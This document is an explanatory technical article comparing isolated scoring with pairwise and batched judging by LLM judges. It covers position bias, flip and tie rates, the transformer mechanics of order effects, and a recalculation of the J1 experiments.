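# Judging answers one at a time or all together: position sensitivity in LLM judges

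## Two ways to ask a model to judge several answers

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text from another language model. A developer sends it a question, one or more answers and instructions, and it returns a score, a label or the name of the better answer. LLM judges became common because many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer for a program to check, and paying people to read thousands of replies is slow and expensive.

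LLM judges are now used to evaluate models, select answers and train models. On benchmarks, they mark the answers that determine how models rank. In best-of-N selection, a system samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. In an experiment in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), picking from 4 samples this way gained 7.8 points on average over taking a single sample, and picking from 40 gained 17.2. In reinforcement learning, the judge's output can be the reward used to train the model. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) obtains that reward by scoring each response on its own, while *MatrixReward* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the judge to compare two responses side by side and choose a winner or a tie on each criterion.

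In isolated scoring, the judge reads each answer in a separate call, and a program compares the scores afterwards. In joint judging, the judge reads two or more answers in one prompt. The order of the answers in a joint prompt can change the verdict, and with many judges it does so often enough to matter. Isolated scoring avoids this problem because each prompt contains only one answer, but the judge can't compare the answers directly.

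Both approaches date from the start of LLM judging. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described both "pairwise comparison" and "single answer grading". They warned that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, and that single grades may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. With GPT-4 as the judge, both formats agreed with human experts on 85% of the first-turn votes in which neither GPT-4 nor the expert declared a tie. There were 859 such votes for pairwise comparison and 739 for single answer grading.

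### One question in four formats

Suppose the question is "Why does bread dough rise before it goes into the oven?" and three answers have come in:

- Brief answer: "Yeast makes gas, and the gas puffs up the dough."
- Full answer: "Yeast digests sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles."
- Wrong answer: "The flour slowly soaks up water and swells."

A developer who wants to know which answer is best can set up the judging in four ways. The prompts in the last two rows of the table list the answers in the order above.

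| Format | What one prompt contains | Prompts for three answers | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring | The question and one answer | 3 | One number per call: 7, 9 and 2 |
| Pairwise judging | The question and two answers, labelled A and B | 3, or 6 with both orders | "A", "B" or "tie" for each pair |
| Listwise ranking | The question and all three answers, numbered | 1 | An ordering: 2, 1, 3 |
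| Batched scoring | The question and all three answers, each under a key | 1 | A score per key: {"1": 7, "2": 9, "3": 2} |

Papers also call isolated scoring pointwise, one-by-one or absolute scoring. A typical prompt comes from *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained judges by reinforcement learning. It tells the judge that it will see several responses to the same question "but only one at a time". The judge must imagine an ideal answer, compare the response with it, and give a score from 0 to 10 with at most one decimal place. The call that scores the brief answer therefore doesn't include the full one.

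In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers at a time. It either names a winner or scores both answers in the same reply. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call these variants pairwise ranking and pairwise scoring. A judge that gives scores has therefore not necessarily assessed each answer separately. For the bread question, the full answer should win two of its pairs and the brief answer one, and a program then ranks the answers by their wins.

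Listwise ranking puts all the answers into one prompt and asks the model to order them. A simpler version asks only for the best answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) used this version with lists of three in *Judging the Judges*, and rotated each list so that every answer appeared in every position exactly once.

Batched scoring is the easiest format to mistake for isolated scoring, because both give one number per answer. A batch may even contain unrelated comments or exam scripts, put in the same prompt to save money. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which a school science student correctly answered that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, graded the answer "correct" on its own, "partial" in two random batches of 25 answers and "correct" in a third. It gave each verdict a probability of at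 least 85%.

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if an item's grade never depends on its context, meaning its slot in the prompt, the other items there and their order. Formally, if *Yᵢ(c)* is the grade of item *i* in context *c*, the grader is separable if *Yᵢ(c)* = *Yᵢ(c′)* for every item and for any two contexts *c* and *c′*. This is stricter than requiring that order not affect the grade, because the grade also can't depend on which other items are in the prompt.

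In this literature, "separate" can also describe how the criteria are judged. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares judging criteria such as relevance and truthfulness in a joint call with judging them in separate calls. Every prompt contains both answers, so all the paper's conditions count as pairwise judging in the sense used above.

### Measuring bias, flips and ties

The ten pairs of answers below are fictitious, and each has a reference label that marks the better answer. A judge sees both answers in one prompt and must pick a winner, and it does this twice for each pair, once in each order. The same judge also scores each answer alone from 0 to 10.

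| Pair | Joint winner, better answer listed first | Joint winner, better answer listed second | Isolated score, better answer | Isolated score, weaker answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | better | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | better | better | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | better | better | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | better | better | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | better | better | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | weaker | weaker | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | better | weaker | 7 | 7 |
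| 8 | better | weaker | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | better | weaker | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | weaker | better | 8 | 8 |

Position bias is a systematic advantage or disadvantage that comes from an answer's place in the prompt. The answer in first place wins 8 calls in the first column of verdicts and 4 in the second, for a total of 12 out of 20, or 60%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports how far this share is from one half, here 0.10. Mikhailov and colleagues score a first-place win as +1, a second-place win as −1 and a tie as 0, then take the mean, here +0.20. When there are no ties, this mean is twice the distance from one half, with a sign that shows which place has the advantage.

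The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when only the arrangement of the prompt changes. The decisions on pairs 7 to 10 reverse, so the flip rate is 40%. If the answer in second place had won pair 9 both times, each place would have won 10 calls and the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 40%. Real judges can also show little position bias and still change many verdicts. In the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had a position score of only +0.01, but just 78% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. If the judge may declare ties, a change from a win to a tie also counts as a flip. For a batch, the flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two arrangements.

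Some authors use "flip rate" to mean something else. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeats a comparison many times and defines the flip rate as the share of trials that depart from the majority verdict, so 43 votes for one answer and 7 for the other give 14%. The protocol also shuffled the two answers between trials, so this rate mixes order effects with randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports flip rates of roughly 3% to 8% from randomness alone, for two judges over ten runs of the same comparison in the same order. A flip rate from swapped answers is therefore hard to interpret without the rate from simple repetition.

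The tie rate is the share of comparisons in which both answers get the same score. In the isolated columns, pairs 5, 7, 8 and 10 tie, so the tie rate is 40%. The flip rate in these columns is zero because swapping two stored scores does not change which is higher.

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the definition used. The joint judge is right in 8 of 10 pairs when the better answer is always first, and in 6 when it is always second. RewardBench, a common test set for judges, always stores the preferred answer first, so a judge that always returned "A" would score 100% on the raw file. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions for that reason. Position-consistent accuracy is stricter and counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Pairs 1 to 5 qualify, which gives 50%.

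Isolated scoring also gets 50% on the strict measure if a tie counts as a miss, because the better answer scores higher only in pairs 1 to 4 and 9. Wang and colleagues instead give half a point for a tie, which raises the isolated result to 70%, equal to the joint judge's average over the two orders. Under Zheng and colleagues' cautious rule for joint verdicts, an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts become a tie. This rule gives the joint judge five correct verdicts, four ties and one error, the same as isolated scoring. The two methods match here because of the invented numbers, and results from real judges may differ.

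Whitehouse and colleagues report flips for pairwise judges and ties for isolated judges in a single column, treating both as the same kind of failure. This is reasonable when measuring accuracy in both orders. In practice, though, a developer can see a tie in the output and break it at random or ask again, but can detect a flip only by running the judge again with the answers swapped.

### Order independence, accuracy and discrimination

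A judge that gives every answer a 7 has a flip rate of zero, because reordering the answers doesn't change its output. Its tie rate is 100%, its position-consistent accuracy is zero, and with half points for ties it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A judge that always picks the first answer also scores 50% when both orders are counted, but its flip rate is 100%. Norman and colleagues point out that this second judge would pass any test of repeatability, since it returns the same output on every run. If a third judge always picks the longer answer, order doesn't affect its choices and it rarely ties, but its accuracy depends on how well length tracks quality.

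These cases call for three separate properties. Order independence means the result is the same however the answers are arranged. Accuracy means the result agrees with a reference, such as human votes or a checked solution. Discrimination means the judge can tell close answers apart and rank them correctly. A judge that gives every answer a 7 is order independent but lacks the other two properties.

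Accuracy and discrimination are easy to confuse, because a judge can score well on average and still fail to separate answers of similar quality. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. The scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. That is harmless in a benchmark that averages over many questions, but best-of-N selection needs one winner per question. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four,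 the system picks at random and gets 0.74 on average instead of 0.90.

A judge may give two answers the same score even when it can detect a difference between them, because the scale is too coarse to express it. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 9, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o assigned to it. On pairs where the most likely scores were equal, comparing these averages was right 72% of the time, with remaining ties counted as half right.

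A judge's choice of a winner also doesn't prove that the answers differ in quality. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers and also score each answer alone. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, yet the same judges kept choosing winners when they compared the answers directly. Either the scores missed real differences or the judges chose winners between equally good answers, and we can't tell which from these data.

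In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs with a known gap in quality. They wrote answers that met between zero and five of five stated requirements, so the gap between two answers could be counted. They also built 60 pairs that differed in wording but met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in every call on these equal pairs, but its choices were almost entirely due to position bias, since it picked the answer in the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60.

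Qwen2.5-32B named a winner in 26% of calls on the equal pairs. A stricter prompt reduced that to zero, but it also cut the share of one-requirement gaps that the judge caught from 94% to 50%, and the judge called ties in the cases it no longer caught. The test of the strict prompt was small, but it shows that a tie rate means little by itself, because the same prompt change removed both invented and real preferences.

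## Why separate calls remove one order effect, and what replaces it

Suppose a judge scores each answer in a separate call, giving answer *aᵢ* the score *sᵢ* = *f*(*q*, *aᵢ*), where *q* is the question and *f* is the model with its fixed instructions. The score doesn't depend on the other answers or their order, so moving *aᵢ* from third place in the candidate list to first leaves *sᵢ* unchanged. If a program then ranks the answers by a symmetric rule, meaning one that uses the scores and ignores list position, reordering the candidates can't change the ranking. Whitehouse and colleagues rely on this when they call single-answer judges "inherently consistent".

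The proof's only assumption about *f* is that it takes one answer at a time. The judge's ranking will not depend on the order of the candidates even if the judge overrates long answers or reacts to the order of the criteria in its rubric, an effect that *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports. The guarantee also requires the software around the model to keep the scores independent and the ranking rule symmetric.

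### Where the guarantee breaks

Calls that look separate may share a conversation. If a developer sends the answers as successive turns of one chat, the judge sees its earlier verdicts when it judges each new answer. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested how earlier verdicts affect 12 models on yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 exchanges whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common verdict over ten runs differed from the most common one without history. Chance accounts for some of these differences, because the runs used random sampling. Five earlier exchanges moved the verdicts about as much as fifty, and even a balanced history pushed the models towards "no". Temkit advises opening a fresh context for each item.

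A stored score can also make one call depend on another. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges that saw a single answer along with a score from an earlier revision round, kept as metadata, and concluded that such scores compromise the independence of the new judgment.

The ranking rule can also bring list order back in. Many sorting functions are stable, so items with equal scores stay in the order in which they arrived. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in recommender systems, where a test list often holds one relevant product followed by 30 irrelevant ones. If all 31 tie, a stable sort always puts the relevant product first, while a random tie-break would put it in the top ten only 10 times in 31. On 30,000 lists of beauty products, one score with many ties reached 0.85 on NDCG@10, a measure from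 0 to 1 that rewards placing the relevant item near the top. The same scores reached only 0.17 when ties were broken with a hash, a fixed scrambling of the user and product identifiers into a number. For a score with few ties, changing the tie-break made almost no difference.

LLM judges tie often enough for this to matter. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, two or more answers shared the top score in 40% to 47% of prompts. When the judges could only accept or reject each answer, the share was 77% to 78%. Gondara and colleagues picked among the tied answers at random. If a program kept the first tied answer instead, the winner would depend on the list order. Developers can check for this without more model calls by shuffling the stored scores and ranking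 them again.

Other systems first handle the answers separately, then compare them in a single prompt to reach a decision. In PRePair, a method from *The Comparative Trap* (2024), the judge reasons about each answer on its own before making a pairwise choice. The puzzle-solving system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) ends with a judge that sees the reasoning behind all the candidate solutions, in the same order on every run, which the paper lists as a limitation. In both systems, the order of the answers in the final prompt can still affect the verdict.

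### What a joint prompt lets through

The usual LLM judge is a decoder-only model, which writes one token at a time and computes each from everything that precedes it. For a batch with texts *x* = (*x₀*, …, *xₖ₋₁*) and verdicts *y₀*, …, *yₖ₋₁*, Xie and Alanwar write the probability of the verdicts as

*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₀*, …, *yₜ₋₁*).

A grader is separable only if each factor depends on the item's own text *xₜ* and nothing else in the batch, which a decoder-only model doesn't enforce. Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other items' texts the text channel, and the influence of the verdicts already written the verdict channel. In the bread example, a model that scores all three answers in one reply has already read the wrong answer and written a 7 for the brief one when it scores the full one. A pairwise judge that only names a winner writes a single verdict, so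 it has a text channel but no verdict channel.

To separate the influence of earlier verdicts from that of the other texts, Xie and Alanwar stopped five models just before they graded a chosen item and edited what came before. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the texts, changed 7% to 23% of decisions, depending on the model and the task. Replacing the texts with the other batch's, while keeping the verdicts, changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, so the two influences overlap. The item in the first slot was also the least sensitive to its neighbours' order, which would be expected if earlier verdicts matter, because it has none before it.

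If a judge scores each answer in a fresh call, the score can't depend on the other answers. Attention masks that hide the answers from one another can achieve the same within one prompt.

### How the architecture produces position bias

Most parts of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, treat a token the same way regardless of its position. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) identifies two exceptions. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the model's representation of the second answer can depend on the first, but not the reverse. Position encoding makes the attention between two tokens depend on their positions. Swapping two answers therefore changes the model's internal representation of both.

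*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that the causal mask favours early text, and that position encodings which weaken attention over distance counteract this bias. In a three-token example, suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last token draws a third of its content from each of the three. After two layers, it draws 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second and third tokens already contain some of the first token's content after one layer.

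*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual connection, which carries each token's own content past the attention step. If half of every layer's output comes through this connection, the shares of influence in the example become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens further increase the influence of tokens near the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured influence of input tokens was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the earlier theory without residual connections.

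A judge that draws heavily on the first answer may not prefer it, though, because it could be swayed by the answer's mistakes as well as its merits. Judges also differ widely in which position they favour and how strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position parameter to three judges' verdicts on text summaries, where negative values indicate a preference for the summary shown second. The values were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. General features of the architecture can't explain this spread alone, so training probably plays a large part. Some of the bias depends on a small part of the network. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), switching off a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, cut the position-bias gap by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

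### A toy model with a slot bonus

A simple model connects the size of the bias to the share of verdicts that reverse when the order is swapped. Let *d* be the quality gap that the judge perceives between answers X and Y, positive if X is better, and let *b* be a positive bonus for whichever answer comes first. X's margin is then *d* + *b* when X comes first and *d* − *b* when Y does. The judge picks X when the margin is positive, so the verdict changes with the order exactly when |*d*| < *b*. If *d* follows a standard normal distribution and *b* = 0.3, this happens for 23.6% of pairs. The answer shown first wins both calls on those pairs and one of the two on the others, so it wins 62% of all calls.

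In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added order effects within a pair to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. *DIAL* (2026) uses this approach for LLM judges.

Judging a pair in a single order reveals only the sum *d* + *b*. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) states more generally that comparison data alone can't separate quality from a judge's taste in presentation unless the evaluator adds an assumption or designs the comparisons to separate them. Swapping the answers is one such design. Gondara and colleagues had each judge compare 500 answers with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, in both orders, on a five-step scale from −2 to +2. If positive margins favour the first slot, the average margins in the two orders are *q* + *b* and −*q* + *b*, where *q* is the mean preference for the candidate, so half their sum is *b*. This gave −0.33 for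 both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, a bias towards the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano, a bias towards the first.

The bonus can build up when a program combines many comparisons. Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament that compared each pair of candidates once, always putting the earlier-listed one first. With four candidates, the first-listed answer won in 67.5% of prompts when Nemotron was the judge, and the last-listed answer won in 44.6% when DeepSeek was. Without a position effect, each share would be about 25%.

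A constant position bonus doesn't fully describe how real judges behave. When Gondara and colleagues had the judges compare an answer with itself, Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92, close to the bonus measured by swapping. But DeepSeek and Qwen declared a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of these comparisons, even though they clearly favored the second slot when the answers differed.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) provides further evidence from four small open-weight judges and 534 pairs with a known better answer. The margin between a judge's scores for the two verdict labels in one order only weakly predicted which verdicts would flip, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If *b* were constant, that margin would nearly determine which verdicts flip, because only narrow wins for the favoured slot could reverse. The bonus therefore probably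 varies from pair to pair, in which case a verdict reverses when |*d*| is smaller than the size of that pair's bonus.

The perceived gap *d* can also be wrong. In the original order, the four judges picked the reference answer in 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdict flipped, which is about chance. They picked it in only 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict didn't flip, which means many stable verdicts were also wrong.

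### How flips become ties

Isolated scoring removes *b* from the toy model but adds rounding. Suppose the judge perceives the same qualities as before and rounds each one to a scale with steps of width *w*. Two answers tie when they round to the same step, so close pairs tie most often and pairs more than *w* apart never do. With *w* = 0.6, about five steps cover nearly all the answers, and 23.2% of pairs tie. About three quarters of the tied pairs are ones that the joint judge with *b* = 0.3 would have reversed.

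The table assumes that the judge perceives quality correctly and that a coin toss settles ties.

| Method in the toy model | Pairs that flip or tie | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Joint judging, one random order, *b* = 0.3 | 23.6% flip | 88.2% |
| Isolated scoring, steps of 0.6 | 23.2% tie | 88.4% |
| Isolated scoring, steps of 0.3 | 11.9% tie | 94.1% |
| Joint judging, both orders, winners only | 23.6% tie | 88.2% |
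| Joint judging, both orders, margins averaged | none | 100% |

Switching from the joint judge to isolated scores with steps of 0.6 eliminates every flip but introduces ties, and accuracy stays the same. Ties are easier to spot than flips, but they add no information about which answer is better. For small values of the slot bonus *b* and the step width *w*, the flip rate is about 0.8*b* and the tie rate about 0.4*w*. In this model, isolated scoring therefore produces fewer ties than the joint judge produces flips when its steps are narrower than twice the slot bonus.

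Scoring scales are coarser in practice than their range suggests. In the study by Gondara and colleagues, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values from 0 to 100, and 75% to almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Two answers drawn at random from the whole pool received the same score 10% to 14% of the time on this scale and 24% to 30% on a scale from 1 to 5.

A program can avoid most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) does this for documents that share a prompt, and 99.6% of the scores within a query and ordering are distinct. The finer scores help only if they reflect differences in quality, as they often did in the test by Wang and colleagues.

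The last two rows of the table use the same two calls and differ only in what the program keeps. Suppose *d* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The margins in X's favour are +0.4 when X comes first and −0.2 when Y does. Their mean is 0.1, which equals *d*, so X wins. If the judge returns only the winners' names, the program receives one vote for X and one for Y and has to declare a tie, because the votes don't show that the first win was larger. Averaging cancels the slot bonus only if the bonus is the same size in both orders and the margins are fine enough to show the difference. Any other error in the perceived gap remains.

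### Order effects and random noise

Random noise can also distort the flip rate in the toy model. If every call adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the margin, a judge with no slot bonus reverses 13% of its verdicts both when the answers swap places and when the same prompt runs twice. With a slot bonus of *b* = 0.3 as well, swapping reverses 24%, about the same as without noise, but repeating the same prompt reverses 12%. A measured flip rate of 24% could therefore come from a pure order effect or from a mixture that is half noise.

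Shaik and colleagues tested 100 pairs with judges that always took the most probable next token. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, so the order accounts for all the changes on those pairs.

Hosted models are harder to make repeatable. When Yagubyan set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero, the share of trials that departed from the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences on the provider's side. If these runs also shuffled the answers, as the main experiment did, some of the remaining variation could be an order effect.

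Xie and Alanwar used two kinds of baseline for batches. Generating the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions on harm and short-answer grading, because of numerical noise. Renaming the item keys or rewording the instruction changed more decisions, with the larger of the two effects ranging from 4.2% to 8.4% depending on the model and task. The second baseline is more demanding because it shows how easily a trivial edit changes a close decision.

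Isolated scores need repeated runs too. When Yagubyan's judges scored the same answer repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the average score gap between the two answers in a pair. With random sampling, the invariance proof shows that reordering the candidates doesn't change the probability of each possible ranking, but two runs can still produce different winners.

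## Experiments with two answers: reversed verdicts and tied scores

Pairwise judges still change many of their verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. In November 2026, Mikhailov and colleagues published a test in which twelve models compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, the judge named a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, then repeated this with the order reversed. On average, 64.8% of the verdicts stayed the same. In 15.0% of cases the judge chose the answer shown first both times, and in 4.2% it chose the answer shown second both times. The remaining 16% must be changes between a win and a tie, so only a little over half of the changed verdicts were full reversals.

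| Judge | Verdicts unchanged by the swap | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |

The judges varied widely around this average. Three small models often failed to return a readable verdict, and excluding them raises the average to 73.4%. Even the most stable judge changed about one verdict in eight. More accurate judges were not always more stable. Qwen3-32B ranked third of the twelve in agreement with human annotators, just behind GPT-5, but changed almost twice as many verdicts as GPT-5 did.

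These figures may overstate the judges' consistency, because they average over criteria on which a tie is usually the right answer. The annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, compared with 13.8% for overall quality, and a judge can easily call two harmless answers a tie in both orders. On the other hand, each judge answered each prompt only once, so some of the changes come from random variation rather than from swapping the answers.

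### Separating order from randomness

Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that some pairs were much less stable than others. On average, about 14% of trials differed from the majority verdict, but the median pair had only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, while eight of the 29 pairs had more than 20%. A single call matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% required a vote over 11 calls.

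Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position, based on "response A" winning the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. This is weak evidence of position bias because the trials shuffled the order and response A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself. The result could reflect the judge's preference for its own answers.

In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues measured the effects of randomness and answer order separately for 15 judges. The judges compared answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and DevBench, which covers software development. On a sample of the pairs, each judge answered the same prompt three times with random sampling on. On MT-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Pro's most common choice accounted for 97% of its repeated trials, so two runs of the same prompt disagreed about 6% of the time. When the answers swapped places, it changed its winner on 38%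 of the pairs. GPT-4 was just as repeatable and changed its winner on 18%. Answer order therefore caused most of the flips for both judges.

The position a judge favours can depend on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench. A correction estimated on one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the competing models differed more in quality. That fits the toy model, but their measure of quality exaggerates the link. They calculate quality from the judges' own win rates and count every inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side, so a judge that often reverses its verdict automatically makes the two models look similar.

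### Two kinds of judge trained on the same pairs

A fair comparison of pairwise and isolated judging requires judges that differ in little else. Whitehouse and colleagues came close with J1. They trained both kinds of judge on the same 22,000 pairs of answers, starting from the same Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

About 17,000 of the pairs began with real requests to chatbots. A model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse answer was a solution with a wrong result. The better answer in each pair was therefore known without human labelling. The training method, GRPO, has the judge produce several judgments of the same input and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward.

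The pairwise judge reads both answers, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. The basic reward is 1 whenever the judge picks the better answer. The judge gets the stricter consistency reward only if it picks the better answer whichever one is shown first.

The isolated judge scores the two answers in separate calls. The training program then compares the scores and gives a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score. The program doesn't give the judge a target score for either answer, such as a 7, so the judge has to develop a scale on which better answers tend to score higher than worse ones.

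Whitehouse and colleagues then tested the judges on two sets of pairs with checkable answers. PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs, drawn from exam questions, mathematics, programming and tasks with precise instructions. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs of answers written by GPT-4o.

Training the 8B pairwise judge on both orders of each pair, instead of one order at random, left its flip rate on PPE Correctness at about 37%. The consistency reward reduced the rate to 28.7%. But the judge's accuracy in a single order stayed between 58% and 59%, because the reward made it consistently wrong on more pairs as well as consistently right on more. Whitehouse and colleagues report this reward only for the 8B judge, so comparisons with the 70B pairwise judge use a version trained without it.

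The isolated judges improved more visibly. The 8B model gave both answers the same score in 25.1% of the PPE pairs before training and 9.4% afterwards. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the isolated judge outperforms the pairwise one on the strict measure, position-consistent accuracy. At 8B, the isolated judge scored 53.8% and the best pairwise judge 43.9%. At 70B, the figures were 65.0% and 61.2%.

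### Giving flips and ties the same credit

The strict measure puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage, because they have to be right in both orders and an isolated judge only has to be right once. If both judges guessed at random, the pairwise judge would be right in both orders 25% of the time. The isolated judge would give the better answer the higher score 50% of the time, provided its scores had enough decimals to avoid ties.

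A fairer comparison gives half a point for each flip and each tie, which matches the results a developer would get in use. Running a pairwise judge once, in a random order, picks the right winner for half of the pairs that flip, and breaking ties at random picks it for half of the tied pairs. The table applies this rule to both J1 judges. Whitehouse and colleagues published the figures for right verdicts and for flips or ties. The last two columns are calculated from those figures and aren't in their paper.

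| Test and model size | Method | Right | Flip or tie | Wrong | Accuracy with half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | Pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |
| PPE Correctness, 8B | Isolated | 53.8% | 9.4% | 36.8% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | Pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 72.2% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | Isolated | 65.0% | 13.7% | 21.3% | 71.9% |
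| JudgeBench, 8B | Pairwise, consistency reward | 45.4% | 26.0% | 28.6% | 58.4% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | Isolated | 57.7% | 8.0% | 34.3% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | Pairwise | 60.0% | 20.6% | 19.4% | 70.3% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | Isolated | 60.0% | 16.6% | 23.4% | 68.3% |

On PPE Correctness, the isolated judge's lead disappears at both model sizes, leaving differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points, which are too small to matter. The half-point figure for a pairwise judge should equal its average accuracy over the two orders. For the 70B judge, that average is 72.6%, which doesn't match the half-point figure, possibly because a few calls returned no readable verdict. The calculation is therefore accurate only to about half a percentage point.

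On JudgeBench, the isolated judge is 3.3 points ahead with the 8B model, and the pairwise judge is 2.0 points ahead with the 70B model. The benchmark has only 350 pairs, so these differences amount to about twelve pairs and seven pairs. Each accuracy has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so chance could explain either difference.

The isolated judges lead on the strict measure because they pick a winner in more pairs, but the "wrong" column shows that they also make more errors. On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs the 8B isolated judge gets right is 9.9 percentage points higher than the 8B pairwise judge's, and the share it gets wrong is 9.4 points higher. At 70B, the differences are 3.8 and 4.4 points. On net, the extra decisions are right about half the time.

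This matters to a developer who can set undecided pairs aside, for example by sending them to a person. The 70B pairwise judge was right on 78.4% of the PPE pairs that it decided the same way in both orders. The isolated judge was right on 75.3% of the pairs it didn't tie, though it left fewer undecided. Both methods need two calls per pair here.

Half a point for a tie makes sense on these tests because one answer in each pair is known to be better. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie between equivalent answers as a sign that the judge has resisted an irrelevant difference, such as citation markers that add no content. If there is a moderate gap in quality, it treats the tie as a loss of information. On a test set like the one by Mikhailov and colleagues, in which people often chose "tie" themselves, a tie that matches the human label should get full credit.

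### Averaging several scores

Averaging repeated scores can break many of the ties. Whitehouse and colleagues had the isolated judge score every answer 32 times and compared the averages. At 70B, accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 65.0%, with single scores and ties counted as misses, to 74.8%. The pairwise judge reached 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts in one order. At 8B, the pairwise judge was slightly ahead, with 61.9% against 60.7%. The isolated method used twice as many calls in this comparison because it had to score both answers.

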